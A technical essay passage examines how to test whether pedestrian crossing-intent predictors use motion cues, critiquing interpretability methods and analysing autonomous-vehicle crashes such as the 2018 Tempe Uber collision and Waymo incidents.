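The most decisive test of a trained crossing predictor would use pairs of clips with the same last frame but different histories. Suppose two clips end with a man one metre from the kerb and 20 metres from a stationary car, with his left foot forward and his eyes on the road. In the first, he has walked at a steady 0.8 m/s. In the second, he has slowed from 2 m/s to 0.8 m/s during the last half second.

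A model that uses only the last frame will give both clips the same probability of crossing, so any difference comes from the earlier frames. The car's speed and the traffic lights must also be the same throughout both clips.

A difference in probability between the clips could still come from pooling. The man covers 40 centimetres in the first clip and 70 in the second, so the second clip's opening frame shows him farther from the kerb. With the camera from the earlier example, the two starting positions are 15 pixels apart if he is walking across the camera's view. A model could use this gap without using the order of the frames. Shuffling the first fifteen frames of both clips would test whether order matters. If the difference in probability remained, the model could be pooling the frames. If it disappeared, the model would probably need them in order, although the unfamiliar input could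 also have disrupted its predictions.

The pairs in *TimeBlind* would not be strict enough for this purpose, because they match the people, objects and background but not the last frame. A video of someone opening a door ends with the door open, and one of someone closing it ends with the door shut, so a model could answer from the last frame alone. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5 with a randomly chosen frame, not the last one.

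Researchers could animate a pedestrian in a simulator to make pairs of clips with identical last frames but different earlier ones. This would show whether the model responds to the earlier frames, but not whether it responds correctly, because an animated pedestrian has no decision to predict. Recordings of real people have known outcomes, but their last frames never match perfectly. To check how closely they match, researchers could train a separate model on the last frames of other recordings and test it on the last frames of the pairs. If it could tell the people who crossed from those who waited, the last frames would still contain differences that help predict crossing.

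With real pairs in which one person crosses and the other waits, the score could be how often the predictor gives the person who crosses the higher probability of crossing. Guessing would get half the pairs right on average, and usually between 40 and 60 out of 100, so getting 70 right would be strong evidence that the predictor uses the earlier frames.

A score near 50 would be harder to interpret, because the histories might not contain enough information to predict the outcome. Researchers could show the same pairs to human viewers. If the viewers did well, the model would be missing something visible. If they also did poorly, the researchers could repeat the test with two seconds of video, though they would first have to retrain a model built for sixteen frames.

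Suitable recordings may be scarce. Neogi and colleagues' JAAD sequences include only 20 people who walked up and stopped, so they could provide at most 20 such pairs, and far fewer if the distance, posture and the car's speed all had to match.

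## Looking inside the networks

A crossing predictor calculates thousands of intermediate numbers as it turns frames into a final probability. It can use a pedestrian's slowing only if some of those numbers change when the pedestrian slows down, though such a change doesn't prove that it does. Researchers can look for such changes in existing networks, or build predictors whose intermediate numbers people can interpret.

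### Units for appearance and units for movement

Each layer of a video network consists of units, and each unit responds to a particular pattern wherever it occurs in the clip. Averaging a unit's response over the whole clip gives a single number. Kowal and colleagues developed a method to test whether that number depends on what the frames look like or on how they change. They applied it to general video networks that recognise human actions, not to crossing predictors.

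The method uses two kinds of video pairs. In a static pair, the two videos contain the same pictures, but in a different random order. In a dynamic pair, the two videos show the same movement in the same order, but a program has repainted them in different styles, which changes their colours, brightness and texture. Kowal and colleagues ran many pairs of each kind through a network and calculated how closely each unit's responses to the two videos matched:

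rᵢ = Cov(z₁ᵢ, z₂ᵢ) / √(Var(z₁ᵢ) × Var(z₂ᵢ))

Here z₁ᵢ and z₂ᵢ are the average responses of unit *i* to the first and second video of a pair, and rᵢ is their correlation across all pairs of one kind. If the correlation is close to 1, the difference between the videos hardly affects the unit. Kowal and colleagues call a unit static if its correlation is above 0.5 only for static pairs, dynamic if it is above 0.5 only for dynamic pairs, and joint if it is above 0.5 for both.

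Here is how the method would classify three imaginary units in a network watching a pedestrian.

| The unit responds to | After shuffling the frames | After repainting the video | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red coat | Same response | Different response | Static |
| A slowing gait | Different response | Same response | Dynamic |
| A forward-leaning posture | Same response | Same response | Joint |

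Posture is visible in a single frame, but repainting preserves the outline of the body, so the posture unit counts as joint. *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (Kowal, Siam and colleagues, 2022), the longer follow-up paper, acknowledges that shape can't be fully separated from movement. A joint unit is therefore not evidence that a network has detected motion.

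Most single-stream video networks had almost only static and joint units in their final layer. I3D, which researchers also use as a crossing predictor, had about the same share of dynamic information as C2D, a network whose filters look at one frame at a time. The main exception was SlowFast, which has two branches that cover the same 64 frames of video. The slow branch receives every eighth frame and the fast branch every second one. The fast branch had many dynamic units and passed some dynamic information to the slow branch.

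The training data also made a difference. The table below shows results for the two branches when trained separately on Kinetics (general human actions), Diving48 (competitive dives) and SSv2 (hands moving objects). SSv2 has pairs of actions that look alike in single frames, such as moving something left to right and right to left.

| Training data | Slow: static | Slow: dynamic | Fast: static | Fast: dynamic |
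|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics | 38.4% | 21.4% | 30.9% | 27.3% |
| Diving48 | 34.0% | 23.1% | 27.3% | 23.8% |
| SSv2 | 32.6% | 23.6% | 23.0% | 28.5% |

These percentages are not simple counts of units. Kowal and colleagues calculate them from a layer's average correlations, with pairs of identical videos as a third category:

dynamic share = e^D / (e^D + e^S + e¹)

D and S are the average correlations for dynamic and static pairs. The slow branch's shares for Kinetics correspond to a dynamic correlation of about 0.37 and a static one of about 0.95. Its dynamic share would have been 16% even if its dynamic correlation had been zero, so the actual share of 21.4% is low. The shares for SSv2 differ somewhat between the two papers, but in both only the fast branch leans towards dynamic information.

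I3D might therefore develop more or fewer dynamic units if trained on crossing data. The same measurement on a crossing predictor would need clips filmed from a stationary car, because camera movement is also dynamic information. A unit that responds to background motion would count as dynamic even if the network did not use the way the pedestrian walked.

A unit may also respond to movement without affecting the answer. Kowal and colleagues tested this by setting units in the final layer of SlowFast to zero. On SSv2, removing 70% of the dynamic units lowered performance by 5% more than removing the same share of static ones, so the network's answers depended somewhat more on the dynamic units.

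They also trained a network while repeatedly switching off units that carried static information. On SSv2, 80% of its units were dynamic, compared with 18% when units were switched off at random, but accuracy was slightly lower, at 54.0% instead of 54.6%. A milder version reached 57% dynamic units and 55.2% accuracy. A large increase in dynamic units therefore made little difference to accuracy, even on a task that requires movement.

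### Reading and changing hidden features

In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) looked for particular features of movement in three transformers that forecast the paths of road users. The networks receive each road user's past positions, orientation, speed and acceleration, as well as a map and the state of the traffic lights, but no video. From these inputs, each network calculates hidden states, lists of 128 numbers that its later layers use to make the forecast.

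A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a feature from a hidden state. For each possible answer, it multiplies each of the 128 numbers by a weight and adds up the results, then chooses the answer with the highest total. Taş and Wagner trained probes to recognise speed, acceleration, direction and type of road user without changing the networks themselves. For one network, RedMotion, the speed probe chose correctly between high, moderate, low and backwards 94.5% of the time on Waymo data.

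Speed was already among the network's inputs, so this result shows only that the network preserved it in a form that is easy to read. A probe of a crossing predictor could mislead in the same way. The sideways drift of a bounding box is the difference between its last and first positions, so a linear calculation can obtain it from the raw box coordinates alone. Researchers would need to compare the probe's accuracy on the hidden states with its accuracy on the raw inputs and on an untrained network.

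Even a feature that the network computes itself may have no effect on its prediction. Suppose a crossing predictor's last hidden state contains two numbers, *k* for how close the person is to the kerb and *s* for how much they are slowing down, and the network calculates its crossing score as 3*k* + 0*s*. A probe could read *s* perfectly, although *s* has no effect on the score. If most people in the clips slow down near the kerb, the probe could also use *k* alone to identify many of the people who are slowing down.

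Changing the hidden state and observing the output is a more direct test. Taş and Wagner did this with control vectors, which are directions in the hidden state along which a feature changes. To find the one for speed, they subtracted the hidden states of slow road users from those of fast ones, and used a statistical method called principal component analysis to condense the differences into a single vector *v*. They then added it to the hidden states while the network was making a forecast:

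h′ = h + τv

The factor τ sets the strength and direction of the change. The inputs stay the same, so any change in the forecast must come from the altered hidden states. In one scene, adding the acceleration vector with τ = −20 changed the forecast for a car at an intersection to hard braking, and τ = 100 changed it to moderate acceleration. In another, increasing the predicted speed of a car that was about to turn right also changed its predicted route, which still followed the lanes.

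These forecasts clearly depend on the part of the hidden state that the vectors alter, but it is less clear which feature that part represents. The acceleration vector is only 11.5 degrees from the speed vector, and only 6.8 degrees from the vector for changing a pedestrian into a vehicle. Taş and Wagner expected this, because vehicles move faster than pedestrians, but it makes adding "acceleration" nearly the same as adding "vehicle". In a crossing predictor, the vector for slowing down could similarly be almost the same as the one for standing near the kerb.

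One way to separate them would be to calculate the vector from clips that end in the same frame, so the person's final position is the same. Researchers should also add random vectors of equal length for comparison, because a large enough change in any direction could push the hidden state outside its normal range and disrupt the prediction.

Taş and Wagner refined their vectors with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that translates a hidden state into a list of features, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the hidden state from that list. The translation step is

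s = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)

where W, b and c are values learned in training and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The training penalises both errors in the reconstruction and large values in *s*, so the autoencoder has to manage with few active features. Taş and Wagner compared fast and slow road users in terms of *s* instead of *h*, and converted the result back into a control vector. With this vector, τ = −50 reduced the predicted speed by about 50%, and the fit between τ and the change in speed improved slightly, with R² rising from 0.969 to 0.984.

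Researchers also use sparse autoencoders to find features they haven't specified in advance. Taş and Wagner instead chose speed, acceleration, direction and type of road user beforehand. Searching for unspecified features could be more useful for crossing predictors, because they may rely on a shortcut that nobody thought to test for.

### Crossing predictors built from concepts

Some crossing predictors have intermediate steps that are supposed to explain their answers. Feng, Carballo and colleagues (2024) designed one, *MulCPred*, that bases its prediction on 50 concepts. It takes five types of input: image patches of the pedestrian, the pose, the local context, the bounding boxes and the car's acceleration. Each type has its own network and ten concepts.

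The prediction takes three steps:

1. The network for each input type converts its frames into a list of features, averaged over space and time.
2. For each concept, a small additional network calculates how much weight to give each feature. The weighted sum is the concept's activation, which is meant to show how strongly the concept is present in the clip.
3. A final linear layer multiplies each activation by the concept's relevance to crossing, which may be positive or negative, and adds up the results.

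A concept with an activation of 0.8 and a relevance of 1.5, for example, adds 1.2 to the crossing score, so anyone can see exactly how much each concept contributed.

It is harder to establish what a concept means. Feng and colleagues looked at the three training samples that activated each concept most and judged what they had in common. Some concepts seemed to represent crosswalks, a pedestrian's lower body or a position on the left of the picture. Others responded to the upper edge of the image or to nothing recognisable. When they left out the part of the training that encourages variety, all ten concepts for the pedestrian's appearance seemed to respond to the black padding around the image. Yet this version was slightly more accurate than the standard one on TITAN, a driving dataset from Tokyo (0.91 compared with 0.90).

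The illustrations of the concepts also make movement hard to recognise. For the image and pose inputs, Feng and colleagues show only the frame with the strongest response, so a concept that responded to shortening steps would appear as a picture of someone's legs, just like one that responded to the legs' position.

Feng and colleagues tested whether the relevance values reflect what determines the prediction by removing concepts and tracking the model's output. They first set all concepts with negative relevance to zero, which should bring the crossing score to its maximum. They then removed the positive concepts one by one, starting with the most relevant, and finally restored the negative ones. The faster the output falls, the smaller the area under its curve. A steady fall from 1 to 0 would give an area of about 0.5.

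For crossing prediction, MulCPred had an area of 0.45 on TITAN and 0.52 on PIE, compared with 0.62 and 0.65 for PCPA, whose attention values Feng and colleagues used in place of relevance. But MulCPred's result follows largely from its design. Its final layer adds up activations multiplied by relevance, so removing a positive concept or restoring a negative one can only lower the sum. The comparison is also uneven, because PCPA has four inputs to remove and MulCPred has 50 concepts. The test doesn't cover how the network calculates the activations, and at that step it could confuse a walking person with a person in a particular place.

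Feng and colleagues then deleted the concepts they couldn't recognise or considered irrelevant, which left 13 of the 50 in the model trained on PIE and 10 in the one trained on TITAN. They tested each model on the other dataset.

| Training and test data | Version | Accuracy | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE, then TITAN | All concepts | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| PIE, then TITAN | Selected concepts | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
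| TITAN, then PIE | All concepts | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| TITAN, then PIE | Selected concepts | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.39 |

They conclude that recognisable concepts generalise better. The model trained on PIE became much more accurate, but its AUC fell to 0.50, so it ranked pedestrians no better than chance. The accuracy probably rose because deleting most of the terms in a sum changes how often the total exceeds the cut-off. Deleting the same number of concepts at random would show whether the choice of concepts mattered.

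When Feng and colleagues retrained MulCPred without the boxes and the car's motion, its accuracy on PIE fell from 0.89 to 0.84, even though the relevance values suggest that these inputs matter less to the model than the images and pose. A concept's effect also depends on how much its activation varies from one pedestrian to the next. A concept with a small relevance value can therefore have a large effect if its activation varies a lot, and a concept whose activation is always the same makes no difference between pedestrians, however large its relevance value.

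Results from a related model confirm that such weights are a poor guide. *Sparse Prototype Network for Explainable Pedestrian Behavior Prediction* (Feng, Carballo and Takeda, 2024) replaced the separate concepts with 50 prototypes shared by all input types. A prototype is a learned list of numbers, and the network measures how closely each input matches it. The same prototype can match a pose in one clip and a sequence of boxes in another. A linear layer turns the matches into a crossing prediction, and another network uses them to forecast the pedestrian's path and future poses.

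On PIE and TITAN combined, the full network had an accuracy of about 0.78. When Feng and colleagues kept only the five prototypes with the largest weights in the final linear layer, accuracy fell to 0.63. When they instead kept the five with the sparsest activations, meaning that they responded strongly to only a few samples, it was 0.75. So the prototypes with the largest weights were not the ones that contributed most to accuracy.

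The path and pose forecasts hardly changed under either selection. They may depend on only a few prototypes, or they may barely depend on the prototypes at all, in which case looking at the prototypes would not explain the forecasts. Removing all 50 would show which is true.

Feng and colleagues also use sparsity to measure how understandable a prototype is. They subtract a prototype's average activation from its five highest activations, divide each difference by the variance, and take the mean. This score depends on the scale of the activations. Halving every activation would halve the differences but reduce the variance to a quarter, so the score would double. The training includes a penalty on large activations, which may account for some of the rise in the average score from 69 to 306 when they added their two extra training terms.

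One of the prototypes they consider unclear matches both a standing person's head position and a car with almost no acceleration. This combination might make sense for a crossing predictor, since someone who stands still while a car keeps its speed is probably waiting for it to pass. If so, the sparsity measure would give a low score to a prototype that represents a real traffic situation.

### Saliency maps and attention weights

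A saliency map colours the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced a network's output. Karim, Li and Qin (2021), in *Towards explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for early anticipation of traffic accidents*, produced such maps for a network that predicts crashes from dashcam video. They used a common method called Grad-CAM, which calculates how much the crash score would change if each unit in an image layer responded slightly more strongly at each point in the picture. The average of these changes is the unit's weight. Grad-CAM then multiplies the unit's response at each point by this weight, adds the results across units and sets negative totals to zero.

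Karim and colleagues compared the maps with the gaze of 12 volunteers who watched 100 of the videos. At the points where people looked during crash videos, Grad-CAM values averaged 1.23 standard deviations above the picture's mean. Three variants of Grad-CAM, applied to the same network, scored 1.23, 1.13 and 0.10. By another measure of agreement, the variant that scored 1.13 was the best of the four methods.

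A map that matches human gaze looks plausible, but it may not identify what caused the prediction. If the network used an irrelevant cue that people ignored, an accurate map would highlight that cue and match human gaze poorly. To test the maps, Karim and colleagues could have covered the highlighted areas and compared the drop in the crash score with the drop from covering other areas of the same size.

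The timing of the predictions suggests that the network may have used such a cue. The clips last five seconds. At the cut-off that detected 80% of the crashes, the network's warning came an average of 4.5 seconds before the crash, so it must usually have come within the first half second of the clip. Other vehicles may sometimes look dangerous that early, but the crash clips may also differ from the ordinary ones in other ways, such as picture quality. A map that highlights the vehicles would not reveal such a difference.

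Another limitation is that a saliency map highlighting a pedestrian's legs would not show whether the crossing predictor was using the legs' position in that frame or their movement since the previous one. The maps by Karim and colleagues also leave out the influence of earlier frames, because they trace the score back only to the current frame's features.

Attention weights seem more direct, because the network itself uses them to combine its inputs. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* presents them as a way to interpret a model with four groups of features: the pedestrian's attention, their position, the traffic situation, and interactions between these. It reports that the weights shift between the groups in ambiguous cases.

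However, the model calculates these weights after a transformer has mixed the four groups. By then, the numbers labelled "position" may also contain information about where the person was looking. The interaction group consists of products of features from the other three, so it overlaps with them from the start. A weight alone also doesn't determine how much a group contributes, because the network multiplies it by the group's values. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a value of 0.1 contributes less than a weight of 0.1 on a value of 2.

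A simple check would be to fix all the weights at 0.25 and see how much the predictions change. If they barely changed, the shifting weights would not explain the predictions.

### Written reasons

Written explanations, such as "waiting for the signal to turn red", are the easiest to understand. In *Can Reasons Help Improve Pedestrian Intent Estimation?*, Khindkar, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024) added reasons like this to the intention labels in PIE and called the result PIE++. They then trained a model, MINDREAD, to predict the intention and the reasons. They state that the reasons are meant to explain the pedestrian's intention, not how the model works.

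The annotators chose from 14 reasons for people who intended to cross and three for people who did not. They could see PIE's intention label while choosing, so they were justifying an answer they already had. The two lists don't overlap, so anyone who knows the reason also knows the intention. None of the 17 reasons mentions the pedestrian's pace or gait. Even if MINDREAD relied on a pedestrian's slowing pace, it would have to output a different reason, such as that the person was waiting for vehicles to slow down.

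MINDREAD does use the reasons in its prediction. It compares the video's features with a numerical representation of each reason's text, and predicts both the intention and the reasons from these comparisons. When Khindkar and colleagues removed this part, accuracy on intention fell from 87.6% to 83.4%. By contrast, training three earlier models to also predict reasons improved their accuracy on intention by less than one percentage point.

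The comparison with the reasons therefore seems to help, but a reason the model scores highly may not be the cause of a particular answer. The model could give a high score to "the ego-vehicle speed is slow" because a crosswalk is visible, if the two often occur together in PIE. Khindkar and colleagues could test this by changing the score for one reason and checking whether the intention prediction changes, as Taş and Wagner did with hidden states.

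The published scores are also inconsistent. With an accuracy of 87.6%, F1 can be at most 2 × 0.876 / (2 × 0.876 + 0.124) = 0.93, but the paper reports 0.95. At least one of the two figures must be wrong or calculated differently.

Khindkar and colleagues asked five people to rate the annotators' reasons, and in 98% of the answers they said that such reasons would increase trust in the model's predictions. But MINDREAD's own reasons were right only 72% of the time. A convincing reason could also increase trust in a prediction that the model made on other grounds.

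*PSI* collects explanations in the raters' own words, which can mention movements that are missing from a fixed list. In the model presented with *PSI* in 2025, one module predicts the crossing intention and another generates the reason. Both receive the same features of the video and the pedestrian's location, but the intention module doesn't receive the reason, so removing the reason module after training wouldn't change the predictions.

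Training rewards the reason module for matching the explanations written by raters who agreed with the majority, and treats the other raters' explanations as incorrect. Suppose most raters thought a man would cross because he was facing the road, while a few thought he would wait because his steps were getting shorter. The module would learn to mention the direction he was facing and avoid mentioning his steps, regardless of which cue the intention module had used.

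Researchers can check a model's written reason for a prediction. If the reason is that a pedestrian is slowing down, they can compare the model's predictions for two clips that end in the same frame, only one of which shows the pedestrian slowing down.

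## What crashes and road use show about safety

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres per second, or about 7 metres during a half-second observation window. If it brakes hard, at 7 m/s², it stops in about 14 metres, which is its speed squared divided by twice the deceleration (13.9² / 14).

If a person steps off the kerb when a car is 20 metres away and will be in its path when it arrives, the outcome depends on when the car starts to brake.

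| Start of braking | Distance left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One second before the step | 34 m | Stops 20 m short |
| At the step | 20 m | Stops 6 m short |
| Half a second after the step | 13 m | Hits the person at 11 km/h |
| One second after the step | 6 m | Hits the person at 37 km/h |

The cues a predictor uses affect safety because they become available at different times. If a model recognises a crossing only from the first stride, the car can't brake before the person steps out. If the model relies on the person standing at the kerb, the car can brake earlier, but it will also brake for people who are waiting. Braking early only for people who are about to cross requires cues that show, before the first step, who will cross and who will wait, as head turning did in the virtual-reality experiment.

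The observation window causes a half-second delay when a person first comes into view, and a single-image model such as EfficientPIE can respond sooner. If a car has already been tracking the person for several seconds, it has the sixteen frames it needs and can update its prediction with each new one.

### Missed crossings and needless braking

A car should brake when the expected harm of driving on exceeds that of braking. If a missed crossing costs M, a needless stop costs N and the probability of crossing is p, this means braking when

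p × M > (1 − p) × N, or p > N / (M + N)

The usual cut-off of 50% is right only if missing a crossing and braking needlessly are equally bad. If missing a crossing is 99 times as bad, the car should brake when the chance of a crossing reaches 1%. But almost anyone near the kerb might have a 1% chance of stepping out, so a predictor that uses only position would make the car brake for nearly everyone there.

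Even a fairly good predictor would cause many needless stops. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 people near the road step out in front of the car, and that the predictor identifies 90% of them and gives a false alarm for 10% of the others. The car then brakes correctly for 9 people and needlessly for 99.

Hard braking can also injure people. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports at least 24 injuries to test drivers from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025. One driver needed 175 days off work after a Waymo robotaxi braked for children in its path, so even justified braking can cause harm. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* describes cars stopping by mistake, for debris that wasn't there and for harmless objects beside the road. Braking can also endanger following traffic. Metzger's (2026) *Self-driving Waymo involved in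 crash in Denver, police say not at fault* reports that in August 2026 another driver ran into the back of a Waymo that, according to the company, was yielding to a pedestrian.

A car can reduce both risks by slowing slightly while the prediction is uncertain. At 30 km/h it stops in 5 metres instead of 14, and gentle braking is less likely to hurt anyone.

### Scoring whole encounters

A car has to make a usable decision about each person rather than each half-second sample. In *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Intentions at Unsignalized Intersections Using Machine Learning*, Lee (2025) scored the same model by person and by sample. The data come from drone footage of intersections without traffic lights in Aachen, Germany. Lee converted the recorded paths to the viewpoint of an approaching car and removed observations in which another vehicle blocked the view.

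The model is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It receives the car's speed, the time until the car would reach the pedestrian, and a measure of the pedestrian's movement towards the car's planned path:

mₜ = vₜ + e^(−12.5Δt) × mₜ₋₁

Here vₜ is the pedestrian's current speed towards that path and Δt is the time since the last observation. The model uses motion by design, but it depends mostly on the latest speeds. With ten observations per second, each earlier speed counts for 29% as much as the one after it, so a speed from three observations ago has a weight of about 2%.

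Lee reports an average accuracy of 91.8% per observation. To score whole encounters, Lee counted a warning only when the model predicted a crossing in ten consecutive observations. Under this rule, the model identified 17 of 45 crossings, a recall of 38%, and gave no false alarms for the 107 people who did not cross. Its accuracy per encounter was 82%, compared with 70% for always predicting that nobody will cross.

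The strict rule probably explains much of the low recall. The dataset has 10,628 observations of 687 encounters, an average of 15.5 each, so a warning requires an unbroken run of ten observations, about two-thirds of an average encounter. Encounters with fewer than ten observations can never produce one. Lee chose the rule because false alarms make drivers stop trusting an assistance system. A looser rule would probably catch more crossings but also cause some false alarms.

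The rule also uses up braking distance, because ten observations span 0.9 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 12.5 metres. Lee's event score doesn't require the warning to come early enough for the car to stop, so some of the 17 successes may have been too late to be useful. A safety score would count a warning only if the car still had room to stop, and would also measure needless stops per hour of driving.

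The accuracy per observation is also uncertain. Lee reports 91.8%, but the table of correct and incorrect predictions gives 76%. The table lists 509 missed crossing observations, a number that also appears in the results for one of the sites, so it may be a copying error. About 104 misses would match the reported accuracy and raise recall from 47% to 81%, which is within the 76% to 87% range that Lee reports for tests on individual sites.

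People who stopped at the kerb were one of the most common sources of error. They can stand still for several seconds before deciding whether to cross, and Lee found that adding their waiting time hardly helped. Data on their glances at the traffic might help, but the drone data contain only their paths.

### The Tempe crash

A test car operated by Uber killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, reconstructed what the car's software had calculated. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows how a system can receive several seconds of measurements but fail to use the information about movement in them.

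Uber's software was a different kind of system from the crossing predictors trained on PIE. It combined cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It first classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", then predicted the object's path from the typical goal for that type and the object's tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already detected it. For example, the software would normally assign a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along the lane.

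The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the tracking history. It treated objects classified as "other" as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
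| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along that lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was walking across the road throughout this period. At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her as if she were standing still. By 1.2 seconds, that manoeuvre was no longer possible.

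Losing the history was only part of the problem. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software had kept the same classification long enough to use some history, but it still predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. A longer history would have shown her moving sideways, but we can't tell whether this would have outweighed the assumption that she would follow the lane.

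Even a correct classification might not have been enough. The software assigned pedestrians a goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing elsewhere from a person's measured velocity, but only while it continuously classified them as a pedestrian. The NTSB concluded that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. The setting therefore misled the software, as it seems to have misled some of the crossing predictors that Azarmi and colleagues tested on people crossing in unlikely places.

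A correct prediction would have left the car room to stop. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and could increase it by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Within these limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph (72 km/h). The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, and still about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before it.

Uber's software delayed emergency braking to avoid false alarms, which made the outcome worse. When it detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to act. By then it could no longer prevent the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

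Volvo's emergency braking system, which was switched off while Uber's software was driving, might have prevented the crash. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. It started braking only 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, but slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. The simulations assumed ideal sensors and a person walking in a straight line at constant speed, so they may overstate how well the system would have worked that night.

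The NTSB concluded that the crash was probably caused by the operator failing to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it and to brake as hard as the system's limits allow, even when it can't avoid a collision.

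A camera-based crossing predictor could lose a pedestrian's motion history in a similar way. If its tracker briefly lost the pedestrian behind a passing cyclist and then treated them as a new person, its observation window would restart. The usual tests on PIE and JAAD can't reveal this problem, because they use annotated boxes.

### People who come into view too late

Some collisions happen before a predictor has any movement to observe. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly between that car and a large SUV in front of it. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h). She reported minor injuries,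 and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), its car detected a pedestrian as soon as she began to emerge from behind an SUV, and braked to under 6 mph before hitting her. In Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If Waymo's account is correct, reading her gait or posture better would hardly have helped, because the SUV hid her until she began to emerge.

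The car could have allowed for a child it couldn't see by driving more slowly. We can estimate how much slower from Waymo's figures. With constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls in proportion to the distance travelled. Braking that cuts its speed from 17 to 6 mph would therefore stop any car that started below

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 16 mph

over the same distance. The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. At 15 mph, the car would probably have stopped before reaching her. Waymo's comparison with a human driver concerns the reaction after she appeared, so it doesn't tell us whether a careful driver would have approached more slowly.

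The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether a Waymo car that struck a child near a school showed appropriate caution, given that children were nearby and parents were dropping them off (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). Many of these cues about the setting are visible in a single frame, and a system that slows down because of them is using static cues sensibly. The Tempe software also used the setting, but it treated the lack of a crosswalk as a reason not to expect anyone to cross.

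Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction*, propose a planning method for cars to handle pedestrians who suddenly emerge from hidden positions. They argue that fixed rules and purely data-driven methods both struggle with the uncertainty. Such a method has to estimate whether an unseen person might be present, whereas a crossing predictor starts with a person the car has already detected.

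Three other cases from 2026 show how much the circumstances vary:

- In October, a Tesla killed a 71-year-old man who was walking across a freeway in Vallejo, California, at about 2:35 a.m. The driver told police that the car was in self-driving mode. Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* (2026) reports that the car was travelling at about 70 mph (113 km/h), and that video shows it braking and swerving. At that speed, stopping at 7 m/s² takes 70 metres. The man had walked in from the right shoulder, so there was some movement to detect, but whether the software could have predicted his path in time depends on when its cameras could first see him.
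- In August, a two-year-old girl fell while crossing a street in San Francisco. Her father said a Waymo stopped within 13 feet (4 metres) of her, while Waymo maintained that the car would not have hit her, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*. She was already crossing, so the prediction that mattered was how long she would stay in the road.
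- Also in August, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, as CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports. A prediction of whether he meant to cross would not have told the Waymo that another car was about to throw him into its path.

Of the collisions described here, only the Tempe crash has a public record detailed enough to show that prediction failed. Prediction may also have failed in the Vallejo crash. In the Santa Monica crash, the main question is how fast the car should have been going before the girl appeared.

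### Crash rates across a fleet

Individual crashes are weak evidence of how often a system fails. Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers over 271.3 million miles in five US metropolitan areas, up to the end of June 2026. Its cars were in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers over the same distance, a reduction of 93%. They were in 82% fewer injury crashes of all kinds.

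Seven crashes are few, but chance alone can't account for the difference. If we treat the human figure as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 84% to 97%. The expected number includes human crashes that nobody reported to the police, which Waymo estimates are 32% of injury crashes. Without them, the expected number falls from 93 to 63, and the reduction is still 89%.

Waymo adjusts the human crash rates for where in each city its cars drive, and counts crashes regardless of fault. The two kinds of driving may still differ, and Waymo acknowledges that no comparison is perfect. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, also found lower crash rates. The institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* identifies 64 driverless crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million miles of driving.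 Engadget reports that the institute estimates roughly 65% fewer crashes overall than with human drivers.

The smallest reduction in Waymo's injury figures is for rear-end crashes. There were 88 of these, 48% fewer than expected. Needless braking could contribute to them, but a car can also be hit from behind when it brakes for good reason, and the total includes any crashes in which the Waymo hit the vehicle in front.

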